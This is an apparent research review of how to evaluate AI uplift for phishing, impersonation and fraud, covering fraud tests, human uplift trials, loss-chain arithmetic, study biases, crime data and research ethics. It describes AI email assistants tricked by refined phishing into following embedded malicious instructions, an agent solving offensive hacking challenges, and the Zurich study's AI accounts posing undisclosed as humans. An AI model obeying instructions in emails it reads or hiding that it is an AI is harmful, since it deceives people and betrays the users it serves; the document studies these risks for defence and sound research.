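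UK AISI's tests are closer to targeted impersonation. Mai (2026) describes tests based on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Evaluators ask a model for help over a series of prompts, as a criminal might, and measure how much assistance it gives. The tests cover three types of criminal, including people with no technical skills. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that, in 20,000 evaluations of 14 models, the risk was about the same as from a basic internet search. Open models without safeguards posed more risk than closed models with them.

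The comparison with an internet search is useful because it measures the result against what criminals already have. However, the tests covered only advice, not agents. A fraudster who knows how to pose as a supplier needs little advice, but might gain a lot from an agent that researches hundreds of bookkeepers and writes to each one. UK AISI has been recruiting researchers to build tests of agents and models that work with sound and images.

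UK AISI's RealityTest, published in June 2026, also tests whether AI systems disclose what they are. It covers the ways users ask whether they are dealing with an AI, in text and speech and in five languages. A system that admits to being an AI when asked would be a poor tool for impersonation, but the result would apply to a fraud only if the system still admitted it under the fraudster's instructions. Many victims also never think to ask.

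### Trials that randomise the attackers

Researchers can also recruit people as attackers and measure how much AI helps them. Paskov and colleagues call such experiments "human uplift studies" and note that they increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing AI.

The research organisation RAND ran a 157-person trial for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre et al.). Half the participants could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, but not social engineering, so the trial provides no direct evidence on impersonation.

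Even a comparison of all participants, about 78 per group, could have a margin of error of 16 percentage points, nearly as large as the novices' 18-point gain on the easiest attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the early questions, perhaps by giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technically skilled participants were 1.4 times as fast, though both gains could be due to chance. Comparing only finishers also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. For example, if AI enabled weaker participants to finish, their slower times would be included in the AI group's average. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so criminals using models without safeguards might gain more.

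Random assignment matters because people improve with practice. In an earlier hacking study, Wan and colleagues had 62 Meta employees attempt one challenge without AI and then a similar one with it. Novices completed 22% more phases with AI and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even a clear gain would have been hard to attribute to AI, because everyone had already practiced for an hour.

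In the RAND trial, human participants using chatbots had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The trial therefore gave little indication of what an agent could do a few months later.

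Sperisen and colleagues could retest the challenges without recruiting anyone because the targets were computers. A vulnerable test machine can run the same software as a real one, although it lacks staff who might notice the attack. There is no equally faithful copy of Ruth Keller, so although an agent might write its emails in minutes, measuring how often people like her would pay still takes experiments with people.

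### Ranking models, ruling out risks and estimating added effects

Simulated victims are most useful for ranking models on a fixed task. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight and notice when a new model does much better than the last. The ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same with different victims, judges and tasks. OpenAI's ranking changed with the task. Deep research obtained the most money in MakeMePay but did worse than GPT-4o in MakeMeSay, a game in which a model tries to get its partner to say a secret word. GPT-4.5 won 72% of those games and deep research won 24%.

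A low score rules out a dangerous capability only if the test brings out the model's full ability and the simulated victim is no harder to fool than real people. OpenAI considers its scores likely lower bounds, because better tools and instructions could improve a model's performance. A weak result with human participants is more reassuring, but only for the kind of deception they faced. Evaluators also need to repeat the test when models or their tools improve, as the RAND challenges showed.

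None of these tests can estimate how much AI adds to the success of impersonation attacks. Meta's spear phishing test and MakeMePay have no human attackers for comparison, and adding some would only partly solve the problem. If human con artists obtained payments from 40% of the simulated victims in MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 would have a lead of 17 percentage points, but only against victims played by GPT-4o. To apply that figure to people, evaluators would need evidence that differences between attackers are about as large with real victims as with simulated ones, which they could get only by testing at least some of the same attacks on people.

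## How far do study results carry over to real targets?

The click rate in an experiment is a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed, because the conditions of most studies raise or lower it. AI's advantage over another kind of attack may carry over better to real targets, but it can also change. Harm also depends on what happens after the click, which few experiments measure.

### From a sent email to a loss

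An email meant to steal a password causes a loss only if it gets through several steps in turn. The probability of a loss is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each calculated among the cases that got through the one before:

P(loss) = P(delivered) × P(seen | delivered) × P(clicked | seen) × P(secret given | clicked) × P(secret usable | given) × P(loss | usable)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 emails with a link to a fake login page. The value below for the share of people who enter a password after clicking comes from a field experiment at a Dutch ministry (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019, *Informing, simulating experience, or both*).

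| Step | Probability | Cases left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 90% | 9,000 | Braunschweig, where the spam filter let the emails through |
| Seen | 50% | 4,500 | Assumption |
| Clicked | 20% | 900 | Chosen to match the 10% of delivered emails in Braunschweig |
| Password given | 68% | 612 | Dutch ministry, staff without prior warning |
| Password usable | 50% | 306 | Assumption |
| Loss | 10% | 31 | Assumption |

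If AI doubles the click rate and nothing else changes, the expected losses double too, from about 31 to about 61.

Now suppose the organisation requires multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from an app. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, found that it cut the risk of compromise by 98.56% for commercial accounts with leaked credentials. In this example, the same reduction would lower the share of usable passwords from 50% to 0.72%. The 10,000 emails would then cause about 0.4 losses on average, and doubling the click rate would raise this to about 0.9. AI would still double the losses, but it would add less than half a loss, compared with 31 without multifactor authentication.

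However, the success rates at later steps may change. People who click only because the email is unusually convincing may become suspicious at the login page. If the extra clickers were half as likely as the others to enter a password, losses without multifactor authentication would rise by 50% instead of 100%.

AI could also improve the later steps. Many of the attackers in Meyer and colleagues' data probably had a leaked password but no contact with its owner. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) points out that phishing can still defeat multifactor authentication. If an agent that talks to its targets got past the second check one time in five, expected losses would rise from 0.4 to about 6 with no extra clicks. An experiment that measured only clicks would miss the whole increase.

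The chain is different for Ruth Keller, the museum bookkeeper. If she believes the roofing firm has changed banks, she makes the payment herself, and a login check does not stop her. The bank may still recover the money. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. The share frozen across all fraudulent payments is probably much lower, because the team can act only when someone reports the fraud quickly and has the transaction details.

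Average probabilities also obscure how much success varies between real campaigns. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed large-scale phishing attacks from start to finish and found that a few highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. An experiment with one or two typical emails may therefore measure the kind of campaign that causes little of the harm. If AI improved mediocre campaigns but not the best ones, most experiments would overstate its effect on the number of victims.

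### How study conditions distort the rate

Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive emails that matched their interests, which probably inflated their click rates. The Dutch ministry study avoided this problem by enrolling 10,929 of 12,567 employees and telling them about the experiment only afterwards. The click rate was still high among employees given no prior warning. About a third of them clicked on a fake notice about mailbox storage, even though it contained deliberate flaws such as a misspelt sender's address.

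Real attackers also select their targets, so a study can underestimate their success rate. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that romance scammers ask about a target's job, family and investments in the first few conversations and drop people who seem unpromising. They probably succeed more often with the people they keep than studies do with volunteers, but their success rate among everyone they first contact may be much lower.

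Advance warnings make the measured rate too low, and the Dutch experiment shows roughly by how much. Some randomly chosen units received three emails about phishing over three weeks, the last one 12 days before the test. Their click rate was 7 percentage points lower than in units without this information, and 16% of them entered a password, compared with 22% of the others. The information therefore prevented about a fifth of the clicks and a quarter of the password entries.

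The true effect may be larger, because one division posted a notice, which staff in every group could read, about an earlier test email. When they exclude that division, Baillon and colleagues estimate that information lowered the password rate by about 8 points instead of 6.

If the announcement in Braunschweig also prevented a fifth of clicks, the click rate for AI spear phishing would have been about 13% without it, instead of 10.4%. But the announcement may have had a stronger effect, because the Braunschweig staff knew that a test was coming, while the Dutch emails only explained phishing in general.

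Letting test emails bypass the spam filter inflates the success rate per email sent. The bias looks small in the Braunschweig study, where the filter flagged almost none of the emails when the team tested it. A criminal who attacks many organisations from the same domains would probably have more emails blocked, because a filter can learn from reports from other organisations. Defences against long conversations may be weaker still. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three popular content filters, which detected none of them.

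**Links opened by software.** Security software often opens the links in an email to check them, and a study may record these visits as clicks. If software opened 2% of the links in two groups with true click rates of 6% and 10%, the researchers would record about 8% and 12%. Counting submitted passwords largely avoids this problem but creates a smaller one, because people can enter false passwords. The Dutch researchers could not tell whether anyone had.

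**Role-play.** Role-players have less to lose than real employees, which probably inflated the success rate of the AI caller that phoned 240 people acting as secretaries. But role-players also give the task their full attention, while a real secretary may answer the phone while busy with something else. Having less to lose probably has a stronger effect when the instructions contain no warning.

The survey by Francia and colleagues measured what participants said they would do, and it could overestimate or underestimate how often real targets would click. Participants had to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting the email and reporting it. They could not choose to ignore it, as people do with much of their email, and the survey required them to read every message. Both features probably made them more likely to say they would open the link. Participants also knew that the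 messages were phishing, which probably made them less likely to say so.

Studies that send each target only one message usually underestimate the success rate per target, because a real attacker can write again. But a failed attempt can put people on guard. In the Dutch experiment, 22% of employees who had received no earlier simulated email gave a password in the final test, compared with 14% of those who had received one with an explanation the same day. People would probably learn less from a failed attempt that nobody explained.

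### Laboratory answers and real clicks

Asking people to judge emails is much easier than sending them deceptive ones, so it would be useful to know whether the judgments predict behaviour. In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) asked participants to rate how suspicious they found a series of real and fake emails, then compared the ratings with how well the phishing emails had worked outside the laboratory. Emails that had deceived more people in real life tended to seem less suspicious to the participants.

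This supports using ratings to predict which of two emails will do better, but not how many people will click, partly because the test conditions differ from ordinary email use. In a shorter version of the test, used in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, participants learned in advance that some of the 40 emails were phishing, then had up to two minutes to rate each one. Ruth gets no warning, and she may spend five seconds on an email while someone waits at her desk. Baillon and colleagues also argue that laboratory studies make phishing too prominent and remove everyday distractions that make people more vulnerable.

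The test also uses a fixed set of emails, so it can't show whether ratings predict clicks on messages personalized for the recipient.

### Does AI's advantage carry over when the rate does not?

Running both arms of an experiment under the same conditions cancels out only some biases, and only for some measures. For example, a warning that halves clicks in both arms turns rates of 6% and 10% into 3% and 5%. The ratio stays at 1.67, but the difference falls from 4 percentage points to 2. If link-checking software instead adds about 2 percentage points of false clicks to each original rate, the difference barely changes, but the ratio falls to about 1.5.

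Other conditions affect the two arms of a study unequally. The table shows the likely direction of the bias in studies that compare AI spear phishing with generic phishing.

| Study condition | AI's measured advantage is probably |
|---|---|
| Volunteers with similar interests | Too small, because one generic message can suit them all |
| Advance warning or regular training | Too large, if the generic email resembles the examples in the training |
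| Filter switched off | Too small, if filters stop more generic emails than personalised ones |
| Role-play or stated intention | Too large or too small |
| Older AI models | Too small |
| One message only | Too small, if the agent would follow up and a bulk sender would not |

The second row probably applies to Braunschweig. Survey respondents there found the human-written password notice less plausible than the AI's emails, though only 19 people completed the survey. Czybik and colleagues think the notice seemed less plausible because it resembled messages from earlier training. Staff elsewhere might click on such a notice more often, which would reduce the AI's advantage.

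Even when a study's result is unbiased, the prediction for another target depends on which measure researchers carry over. Among Braunschweig staff with public information, 6.0% of all those sent the AI's generic email clicked on it, compared with 10.0% for AI spear phishing. The next table uses these rates to predict the click rate for AI spear phishing at two other workplaces.

| Generic click rate at the new workplace | Same ratio (1.67) | Same difference (4 points) | Same odds ratio (1.74) |
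|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 50% | 34% | 43% |

At the first workplace, AI would add either 7 or 40 clicks per 1,000 emails, depending on the assumption. One experiment can't show which assumption is right, because it has only one baseline. The evidence doesn't favour a constant ratio. Human-written emails drew 2.3 times as many clicks as AI-written ones in Braunschweig and about the same number in Heiding's experiment. However, those studies differed in models and methods as well as participants.

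An advantage in clicks also may not carry over to passwords. In the Dutch experiment, men were about 4 percentage points more likely than women to click, but not detectably more likely to give a password. The earlier simulated email reduced clicks by about a quarter and passwords given by more than a third. If using AI to write the emails also affects clicks and passwords differently, a study that measures only clicks could misjudge the size of AI's effect on stolen passwords, or even its direction.

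### What data on real attacks can show

Crime and breach records avoid the artificial conditions of experiments, but they rarely include failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

In 2025, 22,364 complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, about 2% of the total. The share was smaller for the crimes closest to targeted impersonation, at 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (0.5%) and 803 of 191,561 about phishing or spoofing (0.4%). Analysts applied the AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, so these counts are probably too low.

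The phishing complaints that mentioned AI reported an average loss of about $12,800, compared with about $1,100 for all phishing complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes phishing 11 times as damaging, because people who lose a lot have more reason to investigate how it happened and describe it in detail, and a few very large losses can dominate an average of 803 cases.

The FBI did not record AI complaints as a category in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot show a trend either. Even an available trend can be misleading. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Much of this 17-fold increase probably comes from changes in how people report phishing or how the bureau classifies it, since people did not become that much easier to fool in two years.

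Breach data suggest that AI had no dramatic effect on phishing up to late 2025. Verizon found that attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier, although they were using AI to choose targets and gain access. This is weak evidence against a large increase in success, because phishing's share also depends on how often attackers get in by other routes. The exploitation of software flaws grew to 31% of breaches, so phishing breaches could have become more common without gaining share. Better defences could also have offset better attacks.

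*2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, by jcmunera, describes a study of how criminals use AI, in which Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 malicious actors against whom Anthropic had taken action between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical actor sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and fewer than 1% rated as high or critical risk. The sample excludes attackers Anthropic failed to catch and those who used other companies' models or ran an open model privately. The study also covers only what attackers asked for and doesn't measure whether their attacks worked.

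According to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but added that rapid progress in AI might soon make that assessment obsolete. The conclusion fits the evidence that AI mostly saves labour, but Verizon's breach data end in November 2025, a year before the current generation of models. Microsoft's much-quoted 54% click rate adds no evidence about real targets, because it almost certainly comes from Heiding's volunteers.

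Payment tracing can help measure the last step in an attack, the loss, even when the victim never reports it. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. By comparison, people reported $7.2 billion in losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud to the FBI in 2025. But a payment record does not show whether a person or an AI wrote the messages, or how many other targets refused to pay.

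### Why more AI-written attacks do not mean more success per attempt

Suppose criminals send a million phishing emails a year, and one in 1,000 succeeds whether a person or AI writes it. If AI writes 10% of the emails in the first year and 80% in the second, the number of victims of AI-written phishing rises from 100 to 800, while the total stays at 1,000. A journalist could accurately report an eightfold increase in AI phishing victims, even though AI had not raised the total number of victims.

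If the total had doubled because AI made emails cheaper to send, there would be more harm, but the success rate would still be one in 1,000. Investigators would need to count failed attempts as well as victims to tell a rise in volume from a rise in the success rate.

A higher success rate for AI-written attacks would not prove that AI caused the difference, because the most skilled criminals might have adopted AI first.

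The choice of targets can also change results enormously. Czybik and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If generic phishing caused all the other breaches, a spear phishing email would be about 1,900 times as likely as a generic one to lead to a breach. No experiment has found an advantage close to that. Real spear phishers pick people with valuable access and keep trying, so the figure reflects their choice of targets and their persistence as well as personalisation.

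### How results age

An experiment tests a particular model against the defences of its time, and both models and defences change. An attacker using current models against the same Braunschweig staff would probably get more clicks.

But the staff's behaviour will change. The Dutch employees became more careful after a single simulated email, and the effect was still clear 40 days later. If personalised phishing becomes common, people may stop treating a correct job title or project name as a sign that a sender is genuine. AI's advantage over generic phishing would then shrink even as the models improved. Organisations could also remove the opportunity for fraud altogether, for example by having Ruth confirm every change of bank details by phone, using a number she already has.

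These changes affect some results more than others. The finding that a generic email can match a personalised one in a uniform group depends little on the model, but an estimate that AI is worse than a human writer could be outdated by the next model release.

### When an AI assistant reads the mail

Some people now let AI assistants read and answer their email, so the recipient of an attack may be software. We can't predict from studies of human recipients how these assistants will respond. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested them by giving each assistant an email and letting it choose what to do, such as reporting it, archiving it, replying, opening a link or providing information.

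Six assistants handled every phishing email from older public collections safely, but four of them became much more vulnerable when a model wrote new emails and used each assistant's responses to refine its approach. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, changed comparatively little. In a test of nine assistants, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests.

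An assistant's failure to recognise phishing did not always lead to harm. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 often missed the refined emails and followed their instructions. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 also missed many of them but complied less often. The steps of an attack, such as recognition and compliance, are worth measuring separately for assistants, as they are for people.

The compliance rates may not match those of assistants in everyday use. The assistants chose actions and drafted replies, but nothing was carried out, and an employer could require a person's approval before an assistant sends a password. Tan and colleagues also gave the assistants only the email, without any history of dealings with the sender that might have exposed a false supplier. The test does resemble a real threat in one respect, because an attacker can practise on a copy of a commercial assistant as often as they like,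 which they could not do with Ruth.

Assistants could also make failures correlated across recipients. If thousands of people use the same assistant, an email that deceives it once may deceive it in many inboxes.

An assistant that screens email could make attacks less successful overall while increasing AI's relative advantage. Suppose it stops 90% of generic phishing but only 50% of AI spear phishing. A 6% click rate for generic phishing would fall to 0.6%, and a 10% click rate for AI spear phishing would fall to 5%. The AI click rate would go from about 1.7 times the generic rate to more than 8 times. If the assistant stopped the same share of both, the ratio would not change.

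## What do ethics and law allow researchers to do?

The most realistic way to test whether someone would fall for an impersonation attack is to attack them without asking first, because asking would put them on guard. But this gives them no chance to refuse. Ethics rules allow some experiments without prior consent, mainly when the risk is low, the study would not work without deception, and researchers explain the experiment to participants afterwards. AI agents make these conditions harder to meet because they compile information about people without their consent and may send messages that no researcher has read.

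Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz wrote in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* that ethics and accuracy are conflicting requirements. By their standard, an experiment is ethical if it exposes participants to no risk and accurate if its success rate approximates a real attack's. Their own experiment came close to meeting both requirements. Auction site users who fell for the simulated attack entered their passwords on the genuine site, so the researchers could count these users without receiving their passwords. But the users had not agreed to take part. *To Deceive or not to Deceive* describes a legal side of the conflict. People behave differently when they know they are being monitored, but researchers who monitor them secretly face accusations of breaking the law.

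### When can researchers do without consent?

US rules for research on people are based on the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out three principles: respect for people's choices, a balance of harm and benefit, and fairness in who bears the burdens. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) applies these principles to computer research and adds a fourth, respect for the law and the public interest. It is non-binding guidance, but it lists the four conditions under which US regulations let an ethics board waive consent.

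| Condition | How a phishing experiment might meet it |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | The link is harmless and nobody stores a password |
| No adverse effect on people's rights and welfare | The employer never learns who clicked |
| The research would be impracticable otherwise | People who expect an attack respond differently |
| Further information afterwards, where appropriate | The researchers debrief everyone |

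A later revision of the regulations added a fifth condition. Researchers who use identifiable private information must show that they could not practicably do the study if the information were not identifiable.

Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson argued in 2007 that phishing experiments can meet the conditions for a waiver, and that researchers should sometimes skip the debriefing too. They reasoned that someone who ignored the email was not harmed, but might be upset to learn that a university had tried to trick them. kc (2009), in *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, called this an "amazing claim". Under *The Menlo Report*, researchers may argue against debriefing on the grounds that learning of the deception would hurt people more than a malicious attack would. The ethics board then weighs that argument against what researchers could learn from the study.

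By 2018 Finn was recommending more protection. In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments*, he and David Resnik accepted studies without full consent if the researchers minimise risks, protect privacy, let people opt out before the study begins and debrief them afterwards. This is the better position for studies of AI agents, because people whom an agent has profiled may want to know what it found, and they can't object or ask the researchers to delete it unless someone tells them. Even large studies can debrief participants. Baillon and colleagues debriefed more than 10,000 ministry employees the day after the final phishing email, and assured them that having entered personal details would have no consequences.

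Letting people opt out need not reveal much about the study either. A university could tell staff in January that it will run security studies during the year, and let them decline. Few would still be on guard in October. But the people who declined might be the wariest, which would make the measured success rate too high.

### Is everyday risk a fair yardstick?

Researchers usually judge whether a risk is minimal by comparing it with the risks people face anyway. The field experiment in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* went ahead without consent partly because Twitter users are already often misinformed about who runs an account. Gressel and colleagues similarly compared their seven-day deception with everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who they are talking to.

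The comparison can show that an experiment adds little danger, but not that people would accept it. Ruth may put up with criminals' emails because she can't stop them, and still object to one from a university. The comparison also depends on how much crime people already face, so if AI impersonation becomes common, more experiments that use deception will count as minimal risk, even though people will have just as much interest in deciding for themselves whether to take part.

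To study hiring discrimination, some researchers send employers fictitious applications. *Do black lives matter to employers?* gives three conditions for deceiving employers without their consent: no honest method can overcome the same obstacles, the topic matters to society, and the harm to participants and everyone else is minimal. These conditions can also be applied to phishing experiments, which will often meet the first two. The third is harder to meet because a convincing fake may lead people to doubt genuine messages, and an organisation whose name the researchers use may have to deal with the complaints.

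### How five studies handled consent

| Study | What people knew in advance | What the arrangement protected | What the study could not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Mandatory phishing training was coming | Anonymity of those who clicked | Who clicked, or how staff respond without a warning |
| Heiding and colleagues | Targeted marketing emails would come | The choice to receive emails | People who had not volunteered |
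| Figueiredo and colleagues | They would play a secretary | Real secrets | Whether people would reveal their own |
| Gressel and colleagues | They would chat with two partners | Savings and emotional wellbeing | Payments, or attachment over months |
| Francia and colleagues | The emails were simulated phishing | Informed choice | Real clicks |

Employees in Braunschweig could neither refuse the training nor withdraw from it. Neither their university nor the researchers' own institution had an ethics board, a lack that Czybik and colleagues describe as common in Europe. The team instead got approval from data protection officers at both institutions and from the university's administration. The personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, had approved the training and the decision to make it mandatory. A council can stop an employer from harming staff, but its approval is not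 the same as each employee's consent. European researchers can also use an outside committee. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* describes a phishing simulation in a Norwegian hospital that both the hospital and a regional ethics committee cleared.

The council in Braunschweig required anonymous results so that nobody could face retaliation for clicking. People therefore couldn't withdraw their results, because the team would have needed a record of who had clicked to delete them. Czybik and colleagues chose anonymity over withdrawal, but they don't present that choice as a rule for other studies. They also argue that they added little risk, since the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. This argument is stronger for the emails than for the profiles, because generic phishing doesn't require looking up 4,010 people online.

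Heiding's volunteers could refuse to take part, but they did not know that the emails would be phishing. An ethics board approved this design. Afterwards the team explained phishing to all of them and advised them on cleaning up their digital footprint. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* argues that every participant therefore benefited. Under *The Menlo Report*, however, researchers should weigh risks to participants against benefits to society, so teaching participants about phishing is a weak justification for deceiving them. The benefit may also have been small, since training achieved little in the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues.

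Figueiredo and colleagues reached a useful compromise by recruiting only people who had told the recruitment platform they were willing to join studies involving deception. These people had accepted that researchers might mislead them, without knowing how. The team still needed their real names and phone numbers, which it protected by hashing, a process that turns data into codes nobody can directly reverse. Hashing alone is weak protection for phone numbers, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret value before hashing helps, but deleting the numbers is safer.

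The romance-scam study had the most elaborate safeguards. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, banned links and media, and kept the conversations platonic. Software scanned messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a staff member reviewed the chats twice a day. At a moderate warning sign, the team would have paused both chats, phoned the volunteer the same day and offered to let them withdraw. At a severe one, it would have ended the session and referred the volunteer to counselling. The team recorded no such events.

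But participants may have been most distressed when they learned the truth at the debriefing. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Monitoring the chats could not detect distress that began then, so a study like this should also contact participants again some weeks later.

### Profiles of people who never agreed

Researchers can fully inform participants and still use data about people who have not consented. Francia and colleagues told participants that the emails would be fictional and AI-generated, and asked them not to enter confidential information. But participants supplied coworkers' first names, which the survey passed to a commercial model without the coworkers' consent. The intrusion was small, because a first name reveals little and the researchers sent no emails to anyone's inbox.

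An agent that searches the web collects much more. For example, a sample profile from Heiding's tool has a section on the target's colleagues. According to *The Menlo Report*, consent from one member of a group does not imply consent from the others. In Braunschweig, the models also profiled 600 people who would receive only a generic email. The team needed these profiles to form comparable groups and make the comparison fairer, but collecting them intruded on more people's privacy.

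The philosopher Thomas Ploug argued in 2023 for a right not to be subjected to AI profiling based on public data, because AI can combine scattered facts into sensitive predictions on a scale that people can't match. Heiding's team shares the concern, but writes in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that preventing such profiling seems difficult without cutting AI off from the internet. That is a good reason to doubt that a ban would stop criminals, but an ethics board can still limit what researchers collect.

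The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal information even when it is public. Researchers need a legal basis for using it, such as consent or a task in the public interest. If they get the information from a source other than the person it describes, they normally have to inform that person. The law allows exceptions, including when informing people would seriously impair the research, but researchers must then protect those people in other ways. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion or political opinions, which an agent may find without searching for it.

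Czybik and colleagues planned their data handling with the data protection officers. They kept the profiles on secured servers and committed to deleting them after the study, although their web searches still sent staff email addresses to Google. The university's privacy requirements were also one reason why their experiment, the largest on AI spear phishing, tested small, weak local models instead of commercial ones.

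A study can still break the law after an ethics board approves it. *The Menlo Report* warns that researchers may be liable under privacy and trespass laws that require permission, even if the board has waived the consent requirement. Telephone studies also have to follow laws on recording. Several US states, for example, require everyone on a call to agree before anyone records it.

### Borrowed names and unread messages

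Impersonation also affects the colleague whose name the attacker uses. Jagatic and colleagues sent students emails in their friends' names. Their university's ethics board had approved the study, but the researchers did not ask the friends for permission. The university's support centre received 30 complaints, and seven people demanded that the researchers remove their data. Some called the experiment unethical or illegal.

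Czybik and colleagues avoided this by inventing all their senders, but they could not then measure how much a real colleague's name would help an agent. Researchers who want to know could ask for people willing to lend their names, much as one member of each pair lent their voice for cloning in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*

Reviewing messages before they go out protects recipients, but the study then no longer tests an agent working alone. The four emails the Braunschweig team removed were about one in 1,000 of those the models wrote. At that rate, an agent that sent 10,000 emails without review would send about ten that a reviewer would have stopped.

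Having a person check every reply in a conversation would slow the agent down and make it less autonomous. Gressel and colleagues let their AI reply on its own and reviewed the chats afterwards. Later review limits how long a harmful exchange can go on but can't prevent the first bad message, so it is easier to justify with volunteers who agreed to the contact than with strangers.

### Older and distressed people

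Researchers often exclude the people whom deception might hurt most. Gressel and colleagues screened participants to protect people in severe distress. This was reasonable, but the insiders they interviewed described how scammers look for signs of vulnerability such as loneliness, so the study may provide less evidence about the most likely victims. Excluding vulnerable groups from every study would also be unfair to them, because defences would then be based on evidence about other people.

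Age alone is no reason to exclude anyone from a study, because most older people can decide for themselves whether to take part. Reuters and Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on them. The test had no human-written emails for comparison.

### Studies and simulations that went wrong

The best-known failure involved persuasion rather than phishing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts did not disclose that they were AI, although the forum's rules required it. Some posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model inferred the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from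 their past posts.

The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them afterwards. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the study.

The project had two safeguards. A faculty ethics committee had called it exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers also said that they had read every comment before it went online. This could catch abusive language, but it did not protect users who believed they were talking to a rape survivor. Hackenburg and colleagues have since studied AI persuasion with recruited participants, so the team could not easily claim that it had no alternative.

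Employers' phishing simulations have caused distress even without AI. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded, and later learned that there was no bonus and that they had failed a test. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a simulated phishing email claiming there was a case of Ebola on campus. Both organisations apologised.

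The stories in the two emails caused harm even though nothing was stolen. One raised false hopes in a difficult year. The Ebola email frightened people and could also have made them slower to believe a real health warning. An ethics review that covered only how the organisers handled passwords would have missed these harms.

An agent that invents a different story for each person makes such harm harder to rule out. If Ruth had written online about her brother's illness, the agent might pose as his hospital. Researchers should therefore ban topics such as illness, bereavement and dismissal in advance, and accept that criminals, who have no such limits, may succeed more often than the agent does in the study.

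### What should researchers publish?

Research teams differ in what they publish and what they withhold. Czybik and colleagues printed their prompts but withheld their code, which turns an email address into a finished phishing email. They offer the code only to security institutions and academic researchers who pass an ethical review. Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code and the interview transcripts, but released the artificial conversations they had used to test content filters. In August 2025 they also told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the weaknesses they had found.

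*The Menlo Report* points out that criminals may exploit a published weakness faster than others can fix it. This is a strong reason not to release a working attack system, but a weaker reason to withhold success rates, because criminals already know that phishing works and defenders need to know how much AI has changed it.

Withholding material makes a study harder to check, but most of what readers need to judge AI's added effect is of little use to an attacker: how many people were in each arm, what each attacker knew about them, and how many fell for the attack. The messages are a harder case because readers need examples to tell whether two arms differed only in their use of AI, but a collection of the most successful emails would help criminals. Giving other researchers controlled access to the messages is a sensible compromise.

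The results of an unethical study can spread even if the researchers decide not to publish it. The Zurich team reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, and this figure was already circulating when the team abandoned publication. People can still repeat it, but they can't properly check it without a full paper.

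## How should a sound evaluation be designed and reported?

A sound evaluation would randomly assign people in the same organisation to an agent's attack or a comparable human one, use many messages and several writers, and record what people do after they click. Nobody seems to have published a trial like this. It would need about 280 people per arm to show that an agent beats weak generic phishing, but more than 1,000 to show that it does about as well as skilled human writers.

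### A trial in a consenting organisation

Suppose a large employer agrees to host a trial, an ethics board approves it, and staff can opt out some months before it starts. The agent researches everyone who does not opt out. The researchers set aside the people it finds nothing about, because no attacker could send them a tailored message. They sort the others into three bands by how much public information the agent found, then randomly assign people within each band to one of four arms.

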